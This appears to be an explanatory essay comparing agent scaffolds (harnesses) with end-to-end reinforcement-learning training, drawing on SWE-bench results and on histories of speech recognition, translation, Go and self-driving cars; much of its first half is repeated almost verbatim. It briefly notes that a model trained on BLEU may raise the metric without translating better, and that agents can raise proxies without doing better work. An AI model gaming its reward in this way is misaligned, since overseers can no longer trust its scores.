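# Scaffolding versus End-to-End Training as the Driver of Agent Progress

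## What are a scaffold and end-to-end training?

An AI agent is a language model running inside ordinary software that lets it act. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The surrounding software assembles the text that the model reads, carries out the commands that the model writes, handles errors and determines when to stop. Developers call this software a scaffold or a harness. Well-known examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, which are both used to write and repair computer programs.

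Agents have improved a great deal in a few years, and people in the field disagree about why. Some say engineers have learned to build better scaffolds. Others credit end-to-end training, in which developers adjust a model's internal parameters (its weights) on whole agentic tasks, so that the model itself learns how to proceed. Developers usually do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

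### One step of an agent

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. Codex first builds a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, the folders it may write to, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. Codex sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model produces a message without a tool call.

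Every round makes the prompt longer, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the prompt passes a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step Bolin calls compaction. So even in a very simple loop, the scaffold determines what information the model has about earlier rounds.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the step into symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, meaning the history so far plus any stored memory. A context function $c$, which belongs to the scaffold, turns the state into the text that the model reads, $c(s_t)$. The model acts as a policy $\pi$: a probability distribution over possible actions, given that text. The action is one draw from it:

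$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid c(s_t))$$

The scaffold executes $a_t$, receives an observation $o_t$ (such as a file listing or an error message) and combines $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ into the next state, $s_{t+1}$. The model $M$ has weights that determine $\pi$, and the scaffold $H$ determines $c$ and the rule for updating the state. Their combined score on a benchmark is $B(M, H)$. A score $B(M)$ for the model alone is undefined on an agentic task, because the model needs some scaffold, even a minimal one, to run.

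Three benchmarks and one derived measure come up throughout the debate. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues (problem reports) from 12 Python projects, and human annotators checked the issues for clarity. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), the agent's changes are applied to the project's code, and scripts then run the tests. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that an agent must carry out through a command line. GAIA consists of questions with short, checkable answers that an agent must find through web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

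### The parts of a scaffold

The oldest part of a scaffold is the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what its job is. The tools come next, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The details of a tool can matter more than one would guess. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that the engineers who built an agent for SWE-bench spent more time on its tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved to another folder. The engineers stopped these mistakes by making the tool accept only absolute paths, without changing the model.

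Context management is the choice of what goes into $c(s_t)$, including through compaction and retrieval of relevant documents. Memory is whatever is kept outside the context window. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) recommends keeping it in plain files, because logs, code changes and error traces soon outgrow the window, and a model that can use a shell can read them back when it needs them.

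Other parts of a scaffold exist because models make errors. A scaffold can retry after a malformed command or a failed tool call. It can check work before accepting it, most simply by running the project's tests. It can sample several attempts at a task and pick one by vote or test result. It can also call other models, or more copies of the same one, to review a draft or to handle a subtask in a separate context, which keeps the details out of the main one.

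### From fixed workflow to bare loop

Scaffolds differ most in whether the programmer or the model decides the next step. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the sequence of model calls in advance, from agents in a narrower sense, in which the model directs the process itself. Real designs range from one to the other. A chain of prompts, in which each call processes the output of the previous one, is at the workflow end. With routing, the model chooses which of several prepared branches an input follows. In what Anthropic calls an evaluator-optimizer design, one call drafts and another criticises, repeatedly. An orchestrator leaves more to the model, because a central model decides on the subtasks during the run and assigns them to other models. The agent end is just the loop described on the previous pages, in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again.

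A scaffold can be very small. The agent class in *mini-swe-agent*, built by the developers of SWE-bench, is about 100 lines of Python, and they report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified with it. According to the SWE-bench leaderboard, the benchmark's maintainers use this scaffold, with a shell as its only tool, to compare models with each other.

A design's place on this line doesn't determine how much engineering it involves. Codex is at the loop end, but Bolin describes a lot of work on caching, permissions and compaction. Even if fixed sequences of calls are disappearing, the rest of the scaffold may not be.

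### Training on whole tasks

End-to-end training starts from rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final answer, including all the model's outputs and tool results. A program then computes an outcome reward from the final result alone. *VerlTool* (2025) uses a very simple reward for software tasks, which is 1 if the agent terminates normally and all tests pass, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, some form of policy-gradient method, then changes the model's weights so that the actions in better rollouts become more probable and those in worse ones less probable. Over thousands of tasks, this strengthens habits that raise the success rate, such as rereading a file before editing it, even if no programmer thought to specify them.

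All these rollouts and every later use of the model take place in a scaffold. The agents in *SWE-World* (2026), for example, train and run in a minimal scaffold whose three tools are a file editor, a shell and a command for submitting the result. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model paired with a harness, and holds that training on agentic tasks "does not eliminate the harness". Such training changes how developers divide the agent's behaviour between the weights and the software. Weng expects that many improvements to scaffolds may eventually move into the model, while the interface to tools and outside context should remain.

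The dispute is therefore about whether an agent's competence comes from $H$ or from $\pi$. For example, an agent might look for the cause of a bug before it edits anything because a programmer wrote that order into $H$, or because the model learned it as part of $\pi$.

Some systems combine a scaffold with training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) keeps a fixed workflow for repairing software and uses reinforcement learning to improve the model at one stage, writing the repair. This training is aimed at agentic work, but it isn't end-to-end because the model never learns to run the workflow itself.

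### One bug, fixed two ways

One example is a small bug in sqlfluff, a program that checks database queries for style. One of its rules flags the functions IFNULL and NVL and recommends COALESCE instead. The warning should name the function it found. Fixing the bug requires changing a few lines somewhere in a large repository.

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses this bug to illustrate its system, which is a fixed workflow. To locate the fault, the scaffold first gives the model the tree of files and folders. The model names the most suspicious files, and a text-similarity search adds more. The scaffold then shows the model only the class and function headers from the top three files, and the model picks the relevant ones. Next, the scaffold shows the full code of those classes and functions, and the model picks the places to edit. The scaffold samples this last step four times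 and has the model generate ten small edits for each sample, which makes 40 candidate patches.

Next, the model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, again in 40 samples. The scaffold runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that fail to show the bug and keeps the most common of the rest. It also runs the project's existing tests, except any that the model expects a correct fix to break. The scaffold keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, then narrows these to the ones that pass the new test. It ranks the remaining patches by majority vote. The model doesn't choose what to do next at any point in this process.

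With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this workflow resolved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. Xia and colleagues took the decisions away from the model because agents of that time could spend 30 or 40 turns on an issue, and a mistake in one turn could cause mistakes in all the later ones. The workflow's weak point was its checks. It produced tests that reproduced the bug for 213 issues, but the correct, human-written repair passed the test for only 94 of them.

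A model running in a loop with a shell might approach the same bug by searching the repository for the rule's name, opening the file, changing the message, and writing a short script to test the change. It might then find that one of the two functions still gives the old text, fix that, and submit. The scaffold doesn't prescribe these steps, so the model could also skip some or do them in a different order.

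Whether this works depends on the model. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) measured how much training changes the result. They gave an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, shell commands, an editing command, search utilities and a submit command. Before this training, it resolved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, largely because it wrote badly formatted commands. They then had it attempt several thousand other issues ten times each and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, which raised its score to 20%. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model made ten attempts per problem and received a reward of 1 if the final patch passed the tests and 0 if not, with a deduction for running too long. They used these rewards to update the weights after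 each round, which raised the final score to 39%.

In the notation above, $H$ stayed nearly fixed while $M$ changed, so the gain came from the weights. $H$ changed slightly in the last stage of training, when the team doubled the permitted number of turns and the context length; the score before that was 35.7%. Part of the early gain came from the model learning to write commands in the format this scaffold accepts, and it is unclear how much of that would carry over to a different one.

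### Three questions

Arguments about scaffolds and training often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model scores 20% in a bare loop and 35% in an elaborate workflow, that a new model scores 70% and 76%, and that the new model's competitors score within three points of it in either scaffold. The scaffold then explains most of the difference between agents today, because the workflow adds six points while switching between current models changes the new model's score by at most three. The model explains most of the improvement over the years, because the new one scores 50 points higher in the bare loop. Where further effort would help most can't be determined from these scores, because it depends on how much effort it takes to gain six points from the workflow and from another training run.

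On the first question, about differences today, Zhang and colleagues propose splitting the variance of $B(M, H)$ into a share due to the model, a share due to the scaffold and a share due to how well the two fit together. They argue that the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model, but they restrict this claim to long tasks and models of comparable strength, and it depends heavily on that restriction. An old table in *Agentless* illustrates the scaffold's effect. With GPT-4o held fixed, the Moatless scaffold resolved 24.67% of SWE-bench Lite and MentatBot resolved 38%, while swapping GPT-4o for Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside Moatless changed the score by two points. These figures come from a public leaderboard or from the developers, and a different pair of scaffolds could show a much smaller gap, since AutoCodeRover-v2, also with GPT-4o, scored 30.67%.

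## What are a scaffold and end-to-end training?

An AI agent is a language model running inside ordinary software that lets it act. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The surrounding software assembles the text that the model reads, carries out the commands that the model writes, handles errors and determines when to stop. Developers call this software a scaffold or a harness. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both write and repair computer programs.

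Agents have improved a great deal in a few years, and people in the field disagree about why. Some credit better scaffolds. Others credit end-to-end training, in which developers adjust a model's weights (its internal parameters) on whole agentic tasks so that the model itself learns how to proceed. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

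### One step of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. Codex first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may write to, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request, and it ends when the model replies without a tool call.

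Every round makes the prompt longer, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Past a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step Bolin calls compaction. So even in a simple loop, the scaffold determines what the model receives from earlier rounds.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the step into symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, meaning the history so far plus any stored memory. A context function $c$, which belongs to the scaffold, turns the state into the text that the model reads, $c(s_t)$. The model acts as a policy $\pi$: a probability distribution over possible actions, given that text. The action is one draw from it:

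$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid c(s_t))$$

The scaffold executes $a_t$, receives an observation $o_t$ (such as a file listing or an error message), and combines $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ into the next state, $s_{t+1}$. $M$ denotes the model, whose weights determine $\pi$, and $H$ denotes the scaffold, which determines $c$ and the rule for updating the state. The pair's score on a benchmark is $B(M, H)$. $B(M)$ is undefined for an agentic task because a model can only be scored when it runs in some scaffold, even a minimal one.

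Three benchmarks and one derived measure come up throughout the debate. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports, or issues, from 12 Python projects, and human annotators checked the issues for clarity. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), the agent's changes are applied to the project's code, and scripts then run the tests. In Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks through a command line. GAIA consists of questions with short, checkable answers, and finding them takes web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take.

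### The parts of a scaffold

The oldest part is the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what its job is. The next part is the tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. A tool's details can matter more than one would guess. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that the company's engineers spent more time on tools than on the overall prompt when they built an agent for SWE-bench. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved to another folder. The engineers fixed this without changing the model, by making the tool accept only absolute paths.

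Context management means deciding what goes into $c(s_t)$, including through compaction and retrieval of relevant documents. Memory is information kept outside the context window. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, recommends storing memory in plain files because logs, code changes and error traces soon outgrow the window, and a model that can use a shell can read them back when needed.

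Other parts of a scaffold exist because models make errors. A scaffold can retry after a malformed command or a failed tool call. It can check work before accepting it, most simply by running the project's tests. It can sample several attempts at the same task and pick one by vote or test result. It can also call other models, or more copies of the same one, to review a draft or to handle a subtask in a separate context, which keeps the subtask's details out of the main context.

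### From fixed workflow to bare loop

Scaffolds differ most in whether the programmer or the model decides the next step. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the sequence of model calls in advance, from agents in a narrower sense, in which the model directs the process itself. Real designs range between the two. A chain of prompts, in which each call processes the previous call's output, is at the workflow end. Routing lets the model choose which of several prepared branches an input goes down. In what Anthropic calls an evaluator-optimizer design, one call drafts and another criticises, over repeated rounds. An orchestrator design gives the model more control, since a central model creates subtasks as it goes and hands them to other models. The agent end has only a loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again.

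*mini-swe-agent*, by the developers of SWE-bench, shows how little scaffolding an agent can need. Its agent class is about 100 lines of Python, and they report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 74% on SWE-bench Verified with it. According to the SWE-bench leaderboard, the benchmark's maintainers use mini-swe-agent, with a shell as its only tool, to compare models with each other.

A design's place on this line doesn't determine how much engineering it needs. Codex is at the loop end, yet Bolin's account describes a lot of work on caching, permissions and compaction. The claim that scaffolds are disappearing may therefore be true only of fixed sequences of calls.

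### Training on whole tasks

End-to-end training starts from rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final answer, including all the model's outputs and tool results. A program then computes an outcome reward from the final result alone. *VerlTool* (2025) uses about the simplest possible reward for software tasks: 1 if the agent terminates normally and all tests pass, and 0 otherwise. A policy-gradient method then changes the model's weights to make the actions in better rollouts more likely and those in worse rollouts less likely. Over thousands of tasks, this strengthens habits that raise the success rate, such as rereading a file before editing it, even if no programmer thought to write them down.

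All these rollouts take place in a scaffold, and so does every later use of the model. The agents in *SWE-World* (2026), for example, work in a minimal scaffold with a file editor, a shell and a command for submitting the result. In their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Guo, Hao and colleagues treat an agent as a model paired with a harness, and hold that training on agentic tasks "does not eliminate the harness". It changes how developers divide the agent's behaviour between the weights and the software. Weng thinks that many improvements to scaffolds may eventually move into the model, while the interface to tools and outside context should remain.

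The dispute is therefore about where an agent's competence comes from. An agent might look for the cause of a bug before editing anything because a programmer wrote that order into $H$, or because the model learned it in $\pi$.

A system can also combine the two. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) keeps a fixed workflow for repairing software and uses reinforcement learning to improve the model at one stage, writing the repair. This trains the model for agentic work, but not end-to-end, because the model never learns to run the process.

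### One bug, fixed two ways

A small bug in sqlfluff, a program that checks database queries for style, serves as an example. One of the program's rules flags the functions IFNULL and NVL and recommends COALESCE instead. The warning should name the function that the rule found. Fixing it means changing a few lines somewhere in a large repository.

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses this bug to illustrate its system, a fixed workflow. The workflow first locates the fault. The scaffold gives the model the tree of files and folders, and the model lists the most suspicious files; a text-similarity search adds more. The scaffold then shows the model little more than the class and function headers from the top three files, and the model picks the relevant ones. Next, the model gets the full code of those classes and functions and picks the places to edit. The scaffold samples this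 last answer four times and prompts the model for ten small edits per sample, which makes 40 candidate patches.

Next, the model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, again in 40 samples. The scaffold runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that fail to show the bug and keeps the most common of the rest. It also runs the project's existing tests, except any that the model expects a correct fix to break. It keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests and, among these, those that pass the new test. The scaffold then ranks the remaining patches by majority vote, and the model never chooses which step comes next.

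With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this workflow resolved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. Xia and colleagues took the decisions away from the model because agents of that time could spend 30 or 40 turns on an issue, and a mistake in one could lead to mistakes in all the later ones. The workflow's weak spot was its checks. It produced tests that reproduced the bug for 213 issues, but only 94 of those tests accepted the correct, human-written repair.

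A model in a loop with a shell might approach the same bug by searching the repository for the rule's name, opening the file, changing the message, and writing a short script to test the change. It might then find that one of the two functions still gives the old text, and go back to fix it before submitting. It could also take these steps in another order or skip some, because the scaffold doesn't prescribe the sequence.

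Whether this works depends on the model, and Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) measured how much training changes it in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They gave an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, shell commands, an editing command, search utilities and a submit command. Untrained, it resolved only about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, largely because it wrote badly formatted commands. The team then had it attempt several thousand other issues ten times each and fine-tuned it on 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, which raised its score to 20%. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem ten times and received a reward of 1 if the final patch passed the tests and 0 if not, with a deduction for running too long. They updated the weights after each round of attempts, and the final score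 was 39%.

$H$ stayed nearly fixed while $M$ changed, so most of the gain came from the weights. $H$ did change in the last stage of training, when the team doubled the turn limit and the context length; the score before that was 35.7%. Part of the early gain also came from the model learning to write commands in the format this scaffold accepts, and it is unclear how much of that would carry over to a different scaffold.

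### Three questions

Arguments about scaffolds and training often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model scores 20% in a bare loop and 35% in an elaborate workflow, that a new model scores 70% and 76%, and that the new model's competitors are within three points of it in either scaffold. The scaffold then explains most of the difference between agents today, because it is worth six points and the choice of model is worth three. The model explains most of the improvement over the years, because it added 50 points in the bare loop. Where the next unit of effort would help most can't be determined from these scores, because it depends on the resources needed to gain six points from the workflow or from another training run.

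To explain the differences between today's agents, Zhang and colleagues propose splitting the variance of $B(M, H)$ into shares due to the model, the scaffold and the interaction between them. They argue that the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model, but only for long tasks and models of comparable strength. The second condition is important because a strong enough model will beat a weak one in almost any scaffold. In figures that Xia and colleagues collected in 2024, Moatless resolved 24.67% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o, and MentatBot resolved 38% with the same model. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Moatless changed its score by two points. The gap was much smaller between two other systems using GPT-4o, AutoCodeRover-v2 (30.67%) and *Agentless* (32%).

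Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" concerns improvement over the years. It is the thesis that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. An elaborate workflow with a 2024 model resolved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, and a 100-line loop with a later model resolved 74% of SWE-bench Verified. The two sets of issues differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a change that large is hard to attribute to the scaffold. End-to-end training isn't necessarily the cause, because newer models have also had more and better general training on text and code, and $B(M, H)$ cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of training on agentic tasks. The essay *Long-running Agents* attributes longer time horizons mostly to model quality, and keeping a process running for hours or days mostly to the harness.

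Whether to work next on the scaffold or on training depends partly on who is doing the work. A company that builds on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, but it can change one of the scaffold's tools in an afternoon. The choice also depends on how much improvement is still available from each. The model that Golubev and colleagues trained resolved 39% of issues in a single attempt and 58.4% in at least one of ten attempts. A scaffold that could always recognise a successful attempt would gain those additional 19 or so percentage points without any change to the weights. Nobody has such a scaffold, and the faulty tests in *Agentless* suggest how hard it is to build one.

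## What became of engineered pipelines in earlier AI fields?

Other fields of AI have had a version of this dispute. In speech recognition, machine translation, Go and driving, engineers first split the problem into stages and built each one separately. Researchers later trained a single neural network to do most or all of the job. Sutton's bitter lesson rests partly on such cases. "End-to-end" has a wider meaning in these fields than it does for agents. It means that a network goes from raw input to final output, and the network may learn from examples of correct answers instead of from rewards.

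### Speech recognition

A conventional speech recogniser had three main parts. An acoustic model estimated which phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) a short stretch of audio contained. A pronunciation dictionary mapped strings of phonemes to words, and a language model rated how plausible each string of words was. Neural networks were used in these systems from the early 1990s, but they replaced only one stage, as Hannun, Case and colleagues note in *Deep Speech* (2014).

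*Towards End-to-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves and Jaitly, 2014) described an early end-to-end network that turned audio directly into letters. On passages read aloud from the Wall Street Journal, its word error rate was 27.3% on its own and 8.2% with a language model, so it still depended heavily on a component of the older pipelines.

Deep Speech, which Baidu built later that year, was the first such system to beat the best published pipeline on a hard test of telephone conversations, with an error rate of 16.0% against 18.4%. The amount of training data made the difference. With 300 hours of speech, Deep Speech had an error rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.5% for a conventional system. With 2,300 hours, Deep Speech's error rate fell 9.9 points to 16.0%, while a similar conventional system trained on 2,000 hours reached 19.9%, an improvement of only 0.6 points.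 This somewhat overstates how much Deep Speech gained from the extra data, because the 16.0% comes from four networks averaged together and the 25.9% from one.

Baidu threw out the phonemes and the dictionary but kept the language model. For one recording, the network's raw output was "arther n tickets for the game", which the language model corrected to "are there any tickets for the game". A search program kept thousands of candidate transcripts and looked for the letter sequence $c$ with the highest value of

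$$Q(c) = \log P(c \mid x) + \alpha \log P_{lm}(c) + \beta \cdot \text{word\_count}(c)$$

where $x$ is the audio, $P$ comes from the network and $P_{lm}$ from the language model. The team tuned the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on separate data. A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reported recognisers for English and Mandarin that took "essentially no expert knowledge of the languages".

Speech recognition systems dropped the separate language model later. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes Whisper, whose network does the language modelling itself. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web. Whisper still relies on some engineered code, which cuts long recordings into 30-second windows and reruns the network with more randomness if a transcript looks repetitive or improbable. Agent scaffolds contain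 the same kind of retry rule.

### Machine translation

A phrase-based translation system was built from a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. One program matched the words in each pair, and another extracted a table of matching phrases. To translate a new sentence, a search program picked phrases from the table and ordered them, using a language model to keep the result fluent.

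Early end-to-end translation networks lost to phrase-based systems. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) lists scores on a standard English-to-French test using BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. A phrase-based system scored 37.0, while an early six-layer network scored 31.5, or 33.1 with a fix for unknown words. Averaging several of these networks raised the score to 37.5, perhaps the first win over the phrase-based approach. Google's single network reached 38.95 in 2016.

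The best-known result of that paper is a 60% reduction in translation errors, a figure based on quality ratings rather than error counts. Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the percentage is how much of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators the network closed. From Chinese to English, for example, the old system scored 3.69, the network 4.26 and the humans 4.64, so the network closed about 60% of the gap. Across six language directions, the figure ranged from 58% to 87%. The test used 500 isolated sentences per direction from Wikipedia and news sites, and Wu and colleagues left harder and longer texts to later work.

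The public English-French training set had 36 million sentence pairs, and training a basic model on it took about six days on 96 graphics processors. Google's own data was a hundred to a thousand times larger than the public sets. The system no longer used phrase tables, but it still searched over candidate translations, with two hand-written corrections. One compensated for sentence length, and the other penalised translations that skipped part of the source. Together they added about 1.1 BLEU points.

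Google also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward similar to BLEU. The two corrections then added only about 0.2 points, because the model had already learned from training to cover the whole sentence, something engineers had previously written a rule to encourage. But human raters saw no benefit. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human score went from 4.46 to 4.44, and Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data. The raters scored only 500 sentences, so they could have missed a small gain, but the model may also have learned to raise its BLEU score without translating better.

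### Go

Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the moves that lead to wins. Hand-written patterns guided the search. Some researchers instead trained networks on human games to pick moves without search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best earlier network of this kind won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program.

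Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used learned networks to guide its search. One network proposed moves and another estimated who was winning. DeepMind first trained the networks on about 30 million positions from human games and gave them hand-designed features, such as whether a stone could escape capture in a ladder (a forced sequence of moves). AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

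About a year and a half after that match, in 2017, AlphaGo Zero did without human games and designed features. It learned by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the games. MuZero then removed the rules from the search, though the training environment still enforced legal moves and determined the winner. It planned with a learned model of how a position develops and matched AlphaZero at Go.

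Tree search remained through all of these steps, and it added a great deal of playing strength. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and 3,055 for the same network without search. Under the standard Elo formula, the network alone should win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full system. In the notation of agents, the two systems have the same $M$ but different $H$.

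The search was scaffolding, but it was also part of training. The network learned to predict the move the search selected, so each round of search produced better targets for the next round of learning. The bare network's strength therefore came partly from the search.

### Driving

Engineers traditionally divided driving into perceiving the surroundings, locating the car, planning a path and controlling the wheels. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. They reported 98% autonomy on a typical drive, excluding lane changes and turns. They counted each human intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so 98% means about one intervention every five minutes.

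Tesla used this approach in its commercial driving software. Version 12 replaced hand-written code, more than 300,000 lines by Tesla's count, with a network that learned from millions of video clips, according to HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026*.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has become less of an opposite case than people usually suggest. Its researchers built EMMA, a prototype that maps camera data straight to a planned path. They found that it had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power, but Waymo kept refining the idea. The company described its current system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* then concluded that Waymo's commercial cars also run on a model trained end to end.

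Waymo has kept a check outside the driving model. In *Waymo AI*, a personal summary of the same post, the blogger bengravell describes a separate safety validator, which is presumably hand-written. Waymo (2026) argues that a network going from raw pixels to steering commands risks failures that nobody can explain. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button.

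Waymo is well ahead of Tesla in driverless miles. Lambert (2026) calculates in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo averaged 3.90 million a week in the second quarter of 2026, about seven times Tesla's best week of 558,000. In Austin, Tesla's mileage for one week in October exceeded Waymo's weekly average from the spring. In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in total, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not specify whether this includes supervised driving.

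Waymo's structure has not protected it from serious failures. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of them had entered a closed construction zone, months after a recall of nearly 3,900 vehicles for similar failures, so whatever checks the cars had repeatedly failed to prevent this kind of mistake. After the ban, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

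Tesla's record is too short to show that its approach does better. By mid-November, US regulators had eight crash reports for its two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab, which had carried passengers for about two months. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) describes four as bumps below 8 km/h with no driver aboard. The other four involved test cars under human supervision, one of them travelling at 85 km/h.

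None of this isolates the effect of the architecture. Waymo has worked on self-driving for more than 15 years, and its cars carry laser sensors and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras. If Waymo's lead lasts, it might be partly due to the validator, the sensors or the head start.

### When did the pipeline lose?

Pipelines kept their lead over end-to-end networks much longer in speech recognition than in translation. Neural networks were a component of speech systems for about twenty years before one took over the whole task. In translation, Google's network had a clear win about two years after the first competitive networks appeared. Time seems to matter less than having enough data and the computers to use it. For example, Deep Speech reports that the same approach lost to pipelines when trained on 300 hours of speech but beat them when trained on 2,300.

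The data also has to contain a usable training signal. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, objects to treating games as a model for language, because games can generate their own information, while facts and linguistic patterns have to keep coming from people. For speech recognition and translation, people had already produced transcripts and translations. Go needed no human data, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine the winner of each. Driving recordings are plentiful, but most show uneventful trips. Situations such as a police officer standing in a closed lane are rare, and a company can't let its cars learn to handle them through collisions.

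Agent tasks are spread across this range. Software repair is the closest to Go, because an agent can attempt the same issue many times in a sandbox and have each attempt tested automatically. Golubev and colleagues used this to train their model on its own successful attempts. But a software rollout can take dozens of model calls and a bad patch can pass incomplete tests, whereas a game of Go takes little compute and has an exact result. For a market analysis or a legal memo, there is often no automatic check of quality beyond a proxy like BLEU, which a model can learn to raise without doing better work. An agent that sends emails or moves money can also make mistakes that can't be undone, as in driving.

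So trained agents should displace engineered ones first in programming and other work with easy, reliable checks, and later or less completely elsewhere. The four histories also suggest that the parts of a scaffold most at risk are those that contain engineers' knowledge of the subject. Phoneme dictionaries, phrase tables and Go features all contained such knowledge, and all of them were abandoned. A fixed order of steps for repairing a bug, as in *Agentless*, is the same sort of knowledge. Search over several candidates lasted much longer, and its closest equivalent in a scaffold is sampling many attempts and choosing one.

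This pattern comes from four famous cases, three of which are famous because the pipeline lost. A component that survives the switch to end-to-end training may still become unnecessary later. Deep Speech still needed a separate language model in 2014, but Whisper could work without one eight years later.

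## Does the bitter lesson apply to language-model agents?

People who expect training to replace scaffolds often cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods win in the end.

Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to treat the computation they have as fixed, so almost the only way to improve results is to add their own knowledge of the problem. But not long after a typical project ends, far more computation is available, and a method that can use it overtakes one that can't.

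The bitter lesson's historical claim is that when researchers build knowledge into their systems, it always helps in the short term and they find it satisfying, but in the long run progress levels off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes, on this account, from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

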